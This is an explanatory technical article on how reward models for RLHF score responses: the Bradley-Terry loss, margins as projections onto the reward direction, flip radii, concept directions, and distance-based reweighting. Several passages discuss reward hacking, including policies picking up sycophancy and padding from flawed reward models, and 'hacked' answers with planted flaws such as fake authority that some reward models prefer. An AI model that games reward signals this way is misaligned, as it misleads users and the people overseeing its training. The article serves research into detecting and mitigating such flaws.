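# How reward models represent preferences: the margin between chosen and rejected responses, layer by layer

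## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text. It takes a prompt and one response to it, and the number, called the response's score, estimates how much a person would like that response. Developers of chat assistants need this estimate because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. After training on many such comparisons, the model can score any response.

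The scores drive reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT and Claude. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process. Labellers see a prompt and two responses and pick the better one. The one they pick is the chosen response, the other is the rejected response, and together they make a preference pair. Developers then copy the language model they want to improve and train the copy to predict the labellers' choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Another way to use the scores, best-of-N sampling, takes less compute and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy writes N responses, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

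If a reward model's scores reflect wrong preferences, the policy trained on them inherits those preferences, often in amplified form, according to *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026). The paper, which introduces a software library for examining the insides of reward models, therefore calls the reward model the most safety-critical part of the training process. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) lists padding, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) among the faults that policies may pick up this way. Researchers have nonetheless studied reward models mostly from the outside, by checking which response gets the higher score. Nadaf reports that almost no work examines how the difference in score arises inside the network.

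### From tokens to a number

The most common kind of reward model gives one score to a whole response, as Lambert explains in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The term also covers chat models prompted to write a verdict and models that score each step of a chain of reasoning.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the response is "The capital is Canberra." Software joins the two into one text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table supplies a vector for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in the two models that Nadaf examined. These vectors then pass through 32 layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions, so the vector at "Canberra" can receive information from "Australia". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer transforms the vector at each position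 separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector already at that position, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the residual stream at any position is the embedding plus the outputs of 64 sublayers.

A final normalisation step rescales this total to a standard size. The software then keeps only the vector at the last token, because that is the only position with access to the whole prompt and response. In a network built to predict text from left to right, each position receives information only from itself and the positions before it.

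An ordinary language model would now multiply that last vector, $h_{\text{final}}$, by a large matrix to get a value for every possible next token. A reward model has a much smaller reward head in the same place, with one weight for each of the 4,096 numbers. Writing $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response, the score is

$$r(x,y) = w_r^\top h_{\text{final}}(x,y) + b_r .$$

The head multiplies each number in the vector by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b_r$. This is all it does, so for "Canberra" to score higher than "Sydney", the difference must already be present in $h_{\text{final}}$. The network processes each response in a separate pass, so the two responses do not interact inside it.

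### The margin and the Bradley-Terry loss

The margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. Training acts on this quantity through a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that a judge picks $i$ over $j$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} .$$

Lambert derives the training loss from this in a few steps. Replace each strength by the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that scores can take any value, positive or negative. Then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator. With $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $m$ for the margin, the result is

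$$P(y_c > y_r \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) .$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training looks for the network weights that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, and this comes to the same thing as minimising the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m)$$

over all the pairs. This is the Bradley-Terry loss. A few values show how it behaves:

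| Margin | Probability that the chosen response is preferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

If "Canberra" scores 3.5 and "Sydney" 1.0, the margin is 2.5 and the model assigns a probability of 0.92 to the labeller's choice. Scores of 103.5 and 101.0 would give the same probability and the same loss. Adding a constant to every score leaves the margins unchanged, so the constant $b_r$ in the head cancels out. The constant could even differ between prompts without affecting the loss, because the two responses in a pair share a prompt. Since training never compares responses to different prompts, a 3.5 for an answer about Australia and a 1.2 for a poem are no evidence that the answer is better than the poem.

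Raw scores are even less comparable between models. When Lambert and colleagues plotted the scores that different reward models gave to the same responses, the distributions differed in size and shape, and few were centred on zero. The zero point is arbitrary for the reason just given. The spread depends on the training data, the length of training and any scale factor in the loss.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared the plain Bradley-Terry loss with seven alternatives on a model with 27 billion parameters. Several of the alternatives were meant to push harder for wide margins, but none beat the plain loss's average of 93.8% on a standard benchmark. The worst, at 87.6%, was a cross-entropy loss that pushes each chosen score up and each rejected score down separately, without using the difference between them.

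### Two designs: Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM

Nadaf's two models differ mainly at the end of the network. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B has the standard design. Liu and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialized reward head, and trained the model for two passes over about 80,000 preference pairs. Nadaf studied the second version, v0.2, which is also the most-downloaded dedicated reward model among the five that *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) compares.

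Models, rather than people, labelled most of the "human preference" pairs in the first version of the training set. People labelled 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs, GPT-4 labelled 8,504, and ArmoRM, the other model in Nadaf's study, labelled the remaining 59,539, nearly three quarters of the total. ArmoRM scored five responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring became the chosen and rejected responses.

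Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced ArmoRM in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They point out that many datasets begin with graded ratings, which developers then reduce to a label for which response is better. Two responses rated 1 and 5 get the same label as two rated 2 and 3. A single score also doesn't show whether a response did well for being helpful or for being long. ArmoRM therefore predicts the ratings themselves, on 19 labelled objectives that include helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety, verbosity and code readability.

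They built it in stages:

1. They took a Llama-3 8B reward model from an earlier paper that four of them had co-written, already trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and froze it.
2. On top of its last-token vector they fitted a linear layer with 19 outputs, using ordinary regression on ratings that they had rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Each objective thus has its own weight vector.
3. Most objectives turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity, so they subtracted from each one a multiple of the verbosity score, with the multiple set so that the correlation vanished on a reference dataset.
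4. They trained a gating network, a small MLP that takes the frozen model's vector at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights, none negative, that sum to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the adjusted objectives.

The gate lets the standards vary with the prompt. Safety should count heavily when the prompt invites a dangerous answer and hardly at all when the prompt is a maths problem. Only this last stage used preference pairs. Its Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the margin by a trainable factor $\beta$, which starts at 100.

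ArmoRM's gate depends only on the prompt, so the chosen and rejected responses in a pair get the same 19 weights. For any one prompt, ArmoRM's score is therefore a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers in $h_{\text{final}}$, as in Skywork-Reward. These weights change from prompt to prompt, so no single $w_r$ works for all of them. By default, Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 objective vectors, which is workable for averages over many pairs but leaves out the gate.

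ArmoRM also shows that raw margins can mislead. Over about 695 preference pairs in four groups, Nadaf found an average final margin, ignoring sign, of between 4.5 and 9.4 for Skywork-Reward and between 0.02 and 0.10 for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's objectives run on a scale from 0 to 1, and at the starting value of $\beta$ a margin of 0.05 enters the loss as 5, which is within Skywork-Reward's range. Putting 0.05 straight into the sigmoid would instead give a probability of 0.51, wrongly suggesting that ArmoRM could barely tell the responses apart. Margins from the two models can be compared only after dividing each by a reference value from the same model, such as its final margin on the same pair.

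ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward are both built on models from Meta's Llama 3 family, and most of Skywork-Reward's training data was ArmoRM's output. Any similarity in how they work internally is therefore weaker evidence about reward models in general than the same similarity between unrelated models would be.

### What benchmark accuracy records

The figures above come from the RewardBench benchmark. Its four main sections (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning) hold 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response that people have verified. Some pairs differ greatly in quality, while the responses in some coding pairs differ by only a token or two. Lambert and colleagues measure accuracy as the percentage of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Random scores would get 50%.

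Skywork-Reward v0.2 has an accuracy of 93.1% according to Skywork's model card, compared with 90.8% for ArmoRM in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. The first version of Skywork-Reward scored 92.5%, but about 5,000 of its training prompts overlapped with the benchmark's. Skywork removed most of them to produce v0.2, and accuracy rose slightly, so the overlap does not seem to have inflated the first version's score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test that uses mostly unpublished prompts from real users, each with one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The first version of Skywork-Reward scored 73.1% on this test.

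High accuracy is more useful for best-of-N sampling than for reinforcement learning. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the responses the models picked in best-of-16 sampling. In 17 reinforcement learning runs, however, reward models with accuracies from 49.8% to 68.5% produced about equally good policies, and some of the most accurate ones did poorly because they came from a different line of base models than the policy.

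Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so margins of 0.1 and 6 each count as one win. Malik and colleagues made a partial exception for 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Part of the mark on these questions depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers.

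Neither benchmark records what produced a margin. "Canberra" may outscore "Sydney" because the network represents the fact or because that response was longer or sounded more confident, and the win counts the same either way. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including a successor to Skywork-Reward that led RewardBench 2 at the time. In all five, the length of a correct answer affected how often it beat an incorrect one, and wrong answers tended to score higher when stated flatly than when stated with doubt.

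## The margin as a distance along one direction

The reward head applies the same weights to both responses in a pair, and its constant cancels out, so the margin depends only on how their final hidden states differ. Write $h_c$ and $h_r$ for the final hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$m = (w_r^\top h_c + b_r) - (w_r^\top h_r + b_r) = w_r^\top d, \qquad d = h_c - h_r .$$

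The vector $d$ is the difference vector, and its length $\|d\|$ is the representation distance between the two responses. The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between them, which gives

$$m = \|w_r\| \, \|d\| \cos\theta .$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The quantity $\|d\|\cos\theta$ is the distance between the two hidden states measured along the reward direction, the direction of $w_r$. The margin is that distance times the length of $w_r$. Since $w_r$ is the same for every pair, one pair can have a wider margin than another because its hidden states are further apart or because their difference lines up better with the reward direction. Training can change both the separation and the alignment.

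### An example with three coordinates

Suppose that hidden states had three numbers instead of 4,096, and that $b_r = 1$. The two answers about Australia's capital might then look like this:

| | First | Second | Third | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights $w_r$ | 2 | −1 | 0 | |
| "Canberra" (chosen) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |
| "Sydney" (rejected) | 0.5 | 1 | −2 | 1.0 |
| Difference $d$ | 1 | −0.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

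The difference vector has length $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.12$, and $w_r$ has length 2.24. The margin is 2.5, so the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is 2.5 / (2.24 × 5.12), or about 0.22, which is an angle of about 77 degrees.

Most of the distance comes from the third coordinate, which has a weight of zero and so adds nothing to the margin. It accounts for 25 of the 26.25 units of squared distance, or 95%. If the two responses had the same third coordinate, the distance would fall to 1.12 and the cosine would rise to 1, but the margin would still be 2.5.

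A trained head is unlikely to contain a weight of exactly zero, but the geometry is the same. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, only movement along $w_r$ changes the score. The network may use the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to it to represent the topic, the language, or even whether a claim is true, without affecting the score. Two responses can therefore be far apart in the hidden space and still get the same score. This is true only at the very end of the network. In earlier layers, information in any direction can still affect the score, because later sublayers can convert it into movement along $w_r$.

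A cosine of 0.22 is also larger than it looks in a space with so many dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$ in magnitude, or 0.016. Real hidden states don't spread evenly over all directions, so their cosines can be larger than this by chance, but 0.016 is a rough lower bound on the chance level for the cosines below.

### What the final normalisation changes

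The formula uses hidden states as they are after the final normalisation. Llama models use root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation. If $u$ is the residual stream at the last token after the last layer, and $n$ is 4,096, then each coordinate of the final hidden state is

$$h_i = \frac{g_i \, u_i}{s(u)}, \qquad s(u) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i u_i^2} .$$

(The software also adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero.) The numbers $g_i$, called the gain, are learned in training and are the same for every input. Putting this into the score gives

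$$r = \frac{1}{s(u)} \sum_i (w_i g_i) \, u_i + b_r .$$

Replacing each weight $w_i$ with $w_i g_i$ folds the gain into the head. The scale $s(u)$ differs from one response to the next, so it cannot be folded into fixed weights. The score is therefore linear in the normalised state but not in the residual stream.

Dividing each response's weighted sum by its scale can reverse a ranking. For example, if the weighted sums are 6 for the chosen response and 5 for the rejected one, and their scales are 3 and 2, the chosen response scores 1 higher before the division and 0.5 lower after it (2 versus 2.5).

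Directions in the residual stream with zero weight still affect the score, because they change the scale that the normalisation divides by. With folded weights of (2, −1, 0) and a residual stream of (3, 1, 0), the weighted sum is 5, the scale is 1.83, and the score before adding $b_r$ is 2.74. If the third coordinate changes from 0 to 5, the weighted sum is still 5, but the scale rises to 3.42 and the score drops to 1.46. A sublayer can therefore shrink a score towards $b_r$ by writing a lot into the residual stream in directions with zero weight.

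Nadaf treats the whole normalisation as part of $w_r$ and writes the score as an exact sum of contributions from the embedding and the 64 sublayers. But the sum is exact only after dividing each contribution by the scale for that response. The library also omits the normalisation when it projects earlier layers onto $w_r$. Nadaf calls this a small inconsistency and reports that it makes little difference to the estimated depth at which the margin forms.

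Before the gain, every normalised state has the same length, $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so two of them can be at most 128 apart. The margin can grow only if the two states turn away from each other, their difference lines up better with the reward direction, or the folded weights get longer. Making the residual stream larger overall doesn't widen it.

### How firm a ranking is

Two training runs would not produce identical reward heads, so it is useful to know how much $w_r$ would have to change before a ranking flipped. Changing $w_r$ by a vector $\delta$ changes the margin from $m$ to $m + \delta^\top d$. The most efficient way to reduce a positive margin is to point $\delta$ directly against $d$, and then each unit of length in $\delta$ removes $\|d\|$ from the margin. The smallest change that brings the two responses level, which can be called the flip radius, has length

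$$\frac{|m|}{\|d\|} = \|w_r\| \, |\cos\theta| .$$

The absolute value of the cosine is therefore the flip radius divided by the length of $w_r$. In the example, the flip radius is 2.5 / 5.12 = 0.49, or 22% of the length of $w_r$. Moving the weights from (2, −1, 0) to about (1.90, −0.95, −0.48) produces a tie. Nearly all of the change is in the third weight, where a small change is enough because the responses differ so much in the third coordinate. If they had the same third coordinate, the margin would still be 2.5, but the flip radius would be 2.24, the full length of $w_r$. Differences between responses that don't affect the score therefore reduce the change in weights needed to flip the ranking.

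*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to protect a policy from mistakes in its reward model. In the paper's reinforcement learning setup, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, eight in the main experiments. The advantage $A_j$ of response $j$ is its score minus the group's average score. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, so it reinforces a bad response if the reward model's mistakes make that response's advantage positive.

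Their certified sign-preservation radius is the largest amount by which the reward model's parameters can change, in any direction, without flipping the sign of the advantage. If only the head changes, they prove that it equals

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar{h}\|} ,$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average hidden state of the group. In a group of two, $\bar{h}$ is the midpoint between the states, so the top and bottom of the fraction are half the margin and half the distance. The result is the flip radius of the pair.

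A response can have a small radius because its score is close to the group's average or because its hidden state is unusual for the group. The size of the advantage reflects only the first cause. Ono and colleagues also derived the radius for changes to the hidden states instead of the head. It is $|A_j|/\|w_r\|$, which orders responses by the size of the advantage alone. Letting every parameter of the reward model change would be more realistic, and to a first approximation the radius is then never larger than the one for the head. But calculating it takes a separate gradient for each response, and they ran out of memory even with fairly small reward models.

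The training method SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a response with a radius $\Delta_j$ of 0.8 keeps 75% of its advantage. A response with a radius of 0.1 gets a factor of −1, which reverses its update. The method sets $\epsilon$ separately for each batch so that a fixed share of the responses, between 10% and 50% in the settings tested, have a radius below $\epsilon$, which reverses their updates.

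To measure the effect, they trained policies against small reward models and used a stronger model as a proxy for true human preference. The stronger model was Skywork-Reward v0.2 for the two smallest policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the others. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat a reference response, which a person wrote for the summarisation task (TL;DR) and which came from the dataset for the instruction-following task (AlpacaFarm).

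| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Standard method | SignCert-PO | Best of three other protective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 60.0 | 47.0 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 66.0 | 78.3 |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 |
| TL;DR, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 91.2 | 90.0 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 48.6 | 38.3 |
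| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 50.8 | 48.6 |

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six settings, but three of those leads were under 3 points, which variation between training runs could explain. In the one setting it lost, it did no better than the standard method. Ono and colleagues tuned every method by its win rate on the evaluation prompts, so all the trained policies probably look somewhat better than they would on new prompts. SignCert-PO also didn't replace the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original policy. When they made that penalty very weak, response quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

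They also tested whether the head's radius predicts how well an advantage's sign survives changes to the whole network. They added random noise to all the parameters of a one-billion-parameter reward model and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. This frequency had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the radius. Responses with a larger radius were also more likely to have the same advantage sign under Skywork-Reward, so in this experiment these judgements were more often right. The formula doesn't guarantee this, because a reward model that has thoroughly learned a shortcut will have a large radius even where the shortcut is wrong.

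The radius also treats changes to $w_r$ as equally plausible in every direction. But training constrains $w_r$ more tightly in directions along which many training pairs differed, especially pairs with narrow margins. Ono and colleagues describe a Bayesian version that accounts for this, but it needs the reward model's training data, which people who download a finished model often don't have.

### Do concepts line up with the reward direction?

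The formula works for any direction in the hidden space, including one that represents a concept. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from pairs of responses, each with a positive example that shows the concept and a negative one that doesn't. For each concept, the library subtracts the hidden state of the negative example from that of the positive one, averages the differences over the pairs and rescales the average to length 1. Nadaf then measured the cosine between the concept's direction $v$ and $w_r$, and the slope of the score along $v$. To find the slope, Nadaf added $\alpha v$ to the hidden state of a response, for six values of $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, and fitted a line to the change in score. The two ratio columns below show the slope divided by the cosine.

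| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Skywork ratio | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | ArmoRM ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 | 0.05 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 | 0.06 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 | 0.10 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 | 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 | 0.10 |
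| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 | 0.08 |

Nadaf calls the slopes causal, because they come from an intervention, and takes the straight lines on Skywork-Reward as strong evidence that the model represents agreement as a direction. How much the slopes add depends on the layer at which the vectors went in. The library extracts and adds them at the final layer unless the user picks another, and Nadaf's account of the experiment names no other. After the final layer only the normalisation and the head remain. Leaving the normalisation aside, adding $\alpha v$ changes the score by

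$$w_r^\top (\alpha v) = \alpha \, \|w_r\| \cos\theta .$$

This is a straight line whose slope is the cosine times a constant, as it would be for any vector, including a random one. The normalisation would bend the line only if adding a vector of length 2 noticeably changed the size of the whole state.

The Skywork ratios fit this account. They run from 2.82 to 2.95, and the remaining spread of about 4% could come from the gain, which weights the coordinates unequally, and from rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. If the vectors had been added after layer 10, they would have passed through 22 more nonlinear layers. There would then be no reason to expect the same ratio for every concept, and a straight line would have been informative. In the actual experiment, the slopes only repeat what the six cosines already show.

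The ArmoRM ratios vary by more than a factor of two. Nadaf measured ArmoRM's cosines against the average of its 19 objective vectors. That average leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction, so it is not the direction that sets the score for a typical prompt. This mismatch would explain the uneven ratios and may explain some of the low cosines. Nadaf interprets the results to mean that ArmoRM's score doesn't align closely with any single concept.

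The slopes are weaker evidence for that reading than they seem. ArmoRM's slopes are roughly a hundredth of Skywork-Reward's, but its scores are also smaller by about that factor. On the pairs that test helpfulness, the average size of the final margin was 6.4 for Skywork-Reward and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Dividing each model's helpfulness slope by its own margin gives 0.13 and 0.10. For agreement the gap is wider, 0.16 against 0.04, but still far less than a hundredfold.

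### Why confidence and hedging both score well

Skywork-Reward's cosines are 15 to 22 times the size expected by chance. Confidence and hedging are hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, which is that the model rewards agreement, wordiness, formality and so on. They are close to opposites, yet their cosines are 0.261 and 0.245. If the two directions were exact opposites, one cosine would be the negative of the other. Half the sum of the two directions has a projection of 0.253 onto the reward direction, while half their difference has a projection of only 0.008. Almost all of their alignment with the reward direction therefore comes from something they have in common.

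The common part may be general quality. Nadaf says the directions come from contrastive preference pairs, and Skywork-Reward scored the preferred response higher in 93.5% of the curated set that the library provides for such tests. If the positive example was usually also the preferred response, the average margin between positive and negative examples would be positive for every concept, and by the margin formula so would every cosine. Directions that Nadaf extracted in a similar way for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity also point largely the same way on Skywork-Reward, which is consistent with a shared component. Alternatively, the hedging pairs may be labelled the other way round, with the unhedged answer as the positive example. That would explain the hedging result, but not why all the other concepts align too.

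Another of Nadaf's tests provides evidence against a general preference for these concepts. It compares responses with the same content but different confidence or length, and an honest correction with flattering agreement with a false claim. Skywork-Reward gave lower scores to the confident, longer and flattering versions, although its cosines for confidence, verbosity and agreement are all positive. Nadaf suggests that the agreement results differ because the model rewards agreement on substance but penalises flattery. A quality component in the concept directions would explain all three mismatches. However, each comparison used only two or three pairs, so the lower scores could be due to chance differences in wording.

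Nadaf proposes subtracting the agreement direction from $w_r$ to stop a reward model from favouring agreement. If that direction partly represents answer quality, subtracting it would also weaken the model's preference for better answers.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026), an independent study of eight reward models, shows how strongly the choice of pairs affects such cosines. The study paired correct answers to questions about law, policy and compliance with "hacked" answers of about the same length, each with one planted flaw such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. For each model, it took the three or four kinds of flaw the model handled worst and averaged the difference in hidden state, hacked minus correct. With all the pairs included, the cosine between this average difference and $w_r$ had a mean of −0.05 over the eight models and was −0.09 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward.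 With only the pairs in which the model preferred the hacked answer, the figures rose to 0.24 and 0.29.

They conclude that the filtered pairs better isolate what the model rewards when it makes a mistake. But the filter guarantees the positive sign, because it keeps only pairs in which the hacked answer scores higher, so the average difference must point partly along $w_r$. Skywork-Reward's cosine of 0.29 is in the middle of the range that Nadaf found for concepts, yet the cosine over all the pairs with the same flaws was slightly negative. A cosine of that size therefore doesn't prove that the model generally rewards what the pairs have in common. The samples are also small, with about 20 pairs for each kind of flaw before filtering.

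The size of the filtered cosines is informative because it is a flip radius. The filtered cosine was 0.52 for the 1.8-billion-parameter model, the smaller of two InternLM2 reward models in the study. That model's $w_r$ would have to change by about half its length before the average margin on those wrongly ranked pairs reached zero, so a slightly different head would not have avoided these mistakes.

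## How training on preference pairs shapes the hidden states

Training starts with a random reward direction and a network pretrained to predict text, and it changes both. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest. Preference pairs that produce larger gradients change the model more.

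### The update to the reward head

For a pair with margin $m$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dm} = -\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big) = -e .$$

The prediction error $e$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong response. It is close to 1 for a badly misranked pair, 0.5 for a tie and close to 0 for a pair that the model ranks correctly with confidence. Since $m = w_r^\top d$, a change in $w_r$ affects the margin in proportion to the difference vector $d$. The chain rule then gives the gradient for the head and the training step, with $\eta$ for the learning rate:

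$$\nabla_{w_r} \mathcal{L} = -e\,d, \qquad w_r \leftarrow w_r + \eta\, e\, d .$$

Each preference pair adds a multiple of its difference vector to the reward direction $w_r$. If the hidden states stayed fixed, the trained $w_r$ would be its random starting value plus a weighted sum of the difference vectors in the training data.

This sum includes differences that had nothing to do with the labeller's choice. In the three-number example about Australia's capital, the difference vector was (1, −0.5, 5), and the third coordinate did not affect the score. A training step on that pair would still change the third weight five times as much as the first. Over thousands of pairs, irrelevant differences mostly cancel because they point in different directions. But those that often accompany the chosen response, such as extra length, add up and become part of the reward direction.

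The length of the head's gradient is $e\,\|d\|$, so it depends on the representation distance as well as the error. Take two pairs that the model misranks equally, both with a margin of −1 and therefore an error of 0.73. In one pair the hidden states are 1 apart, and in the other they are 10 apart:

| | Close pair | Distant pair |
|---|---|---|
| Representation distance | 1 | 10 |
| Length of the head's gradient | 0.73 | 7.3 |
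| Margin after one step with $\eta = 0.01$ | −0.993 | −0.27 |

The distant pair changes the head ten times as much as the close pair does. Its margin changes a hundred times as much, because the margin is the product of $w_r$ and $d$, and the distance scales both the change in $w_r$ and $d$ itself. One step corrects most of the error on the distant pair and almost none of the error on the close pair.

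### The rest of the network

The loss also pushes the chosen response's final hidden state along $w_r$ and the rejected response's state in the opposite direction. Both pushes have length $e\,\|w_r\|$, however far apart the states are. The distance still affects the weight update, because the same weights produce both states. When two responses are nearly identical, a weight change that raises one score usually raises the other almost as much, so the two pushes nearly cancel in the update.

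Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, turn this into a bound. Write $\phi$ for all the weights below the head, and $J_c$ and $J_r$ for the matrices that describe how each response's final hidden state changes as those weights change. The gradient for the network is

$$\nabla_\phi \mathcal{L} = -e\,(J_c - J_r)^\top w_r .$$

They assume that the two matrices differ by at most a constant $L$ times the representation distance, $\|J_c - J_r\| \le L\,\|d\|$. Combining the network's part with the head's then gives

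$$\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\| \le e\,\|d\|\,\sqrt{1 + L^2\|w_r\|^2} .$$

The assumption is stronger than it looks because it compares outputs, whereas smoothness conditions usually limit how much a function changes when its input changes a little. It implies that if two different responses had the same final hidden state, no training step could begin to separate them. In a real network, different texts could reach the same final state through different intermediate states, and a change in the weights could then separate them. The result is also only an upper limit, so a distant pair could still have a small gradient.

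The better evidence comes from measurements by Xie and colleagues, who compared each pair's representation distance with the length of its full gradient divided by the error. The correlation was 0.93 for Google's gemma-2b-it, a chat model with about 2 billion parameters. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later. When they grouped pairs by margin, so that the error was nearly constant within each group, gradients still grew with distance.

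Across the four sections of RewardBench, reasoning pairs were closest together and had the smallest gradients on average, because the two responses in a reasoning pair can be nearly identical. In one pair, both responses are Go programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number, and they differ only in a single variable name, which makes one of them wrong. A safety pair may instead consist of a refusal and a page of harmful instructions.

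### Reweighting pairs by distance

NormBT, the method that Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that falls as the distance grows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NormBT}} = -\,\omega \log \sigma(m), \qquad \omega = \frac{\mu}{\|d\| + \epsilon} .$$

Here $\mu$ is a running average of the representation distance and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. After each batch, the new $\mu$ is 0.9 times the old value plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. Training treats $\omega$ as a fixed number, so the network can't lower its loss just by moving responses further apart.

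If the average distance is 5, NormBT gives the close pair in the example above a weight of 5 and the distant pair a weight of 0.5. Both pairs then produce a head gradient of length 3.7, but the distant pair's margin still moves ten times as far per step.

Xie and colleagues trained both base models on two sets of 80,000 pairs. One was a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which combines several open preference datasets, and the other was the cleaned Skywork-Reward training set. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning section and the average over all four sections.

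| Training data and base model | Reasoning, plain loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, plain loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, gemma-2b-it | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Unified-Feedback, Llama-3.2-3B | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Skywork, gemma-2b-it | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

NormBT's gain on Reasoning averages 5.3 points, while changes in the other sections range from −2.2 to +2.5 points. When Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs, the Reasoning gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 points. Among the benchmark pairs ranked correctly under only one of the two losses, NormBT's advantage was largest where the responses were close together, as expected from the gradient analysis.

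Some of the gain may come from something other than balancing close and distant pairs. Gradient clipping, a standard technique that caps the length of the combined gradient, raised the Reasoning score from 75.4 to 78.0 in a single run with the first setting in the table. NormBT's results also depend on its running average. Without it, the Reasoning score in that setting dropped to 65.0, about ten points below the score with the plain loss.

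All these runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Many developers instead use Adam, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Adam does this after the gradients of the pairs in a batch are summed, so it should preserve the imbalance within a batch, but these experiments did not test that.

### When small updates are appropriate

Two responses can have similar hidden states because the network fails to encode a decisive difference between them or because they barely differ. The plain loss gives both kinds of pair a small update, and NormBT enlarges both updates.

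Suppose that two near-duplicate responses are 0.5 apart, with a margin near zero and a label chosen at random. Under the plain loss, the pair's head gradient has a length of 0.25. If the average distance is 5, NormBT multiplies this by 10, which gives the random label as much influence on the head as the label of a pair with the same margin at the average distance. Random labels would mainly add noise, but a consistent labelling habit would do more damage. If labellers usually break ties in favour of the longer response, for example, NormBT would amplify a preference for length.

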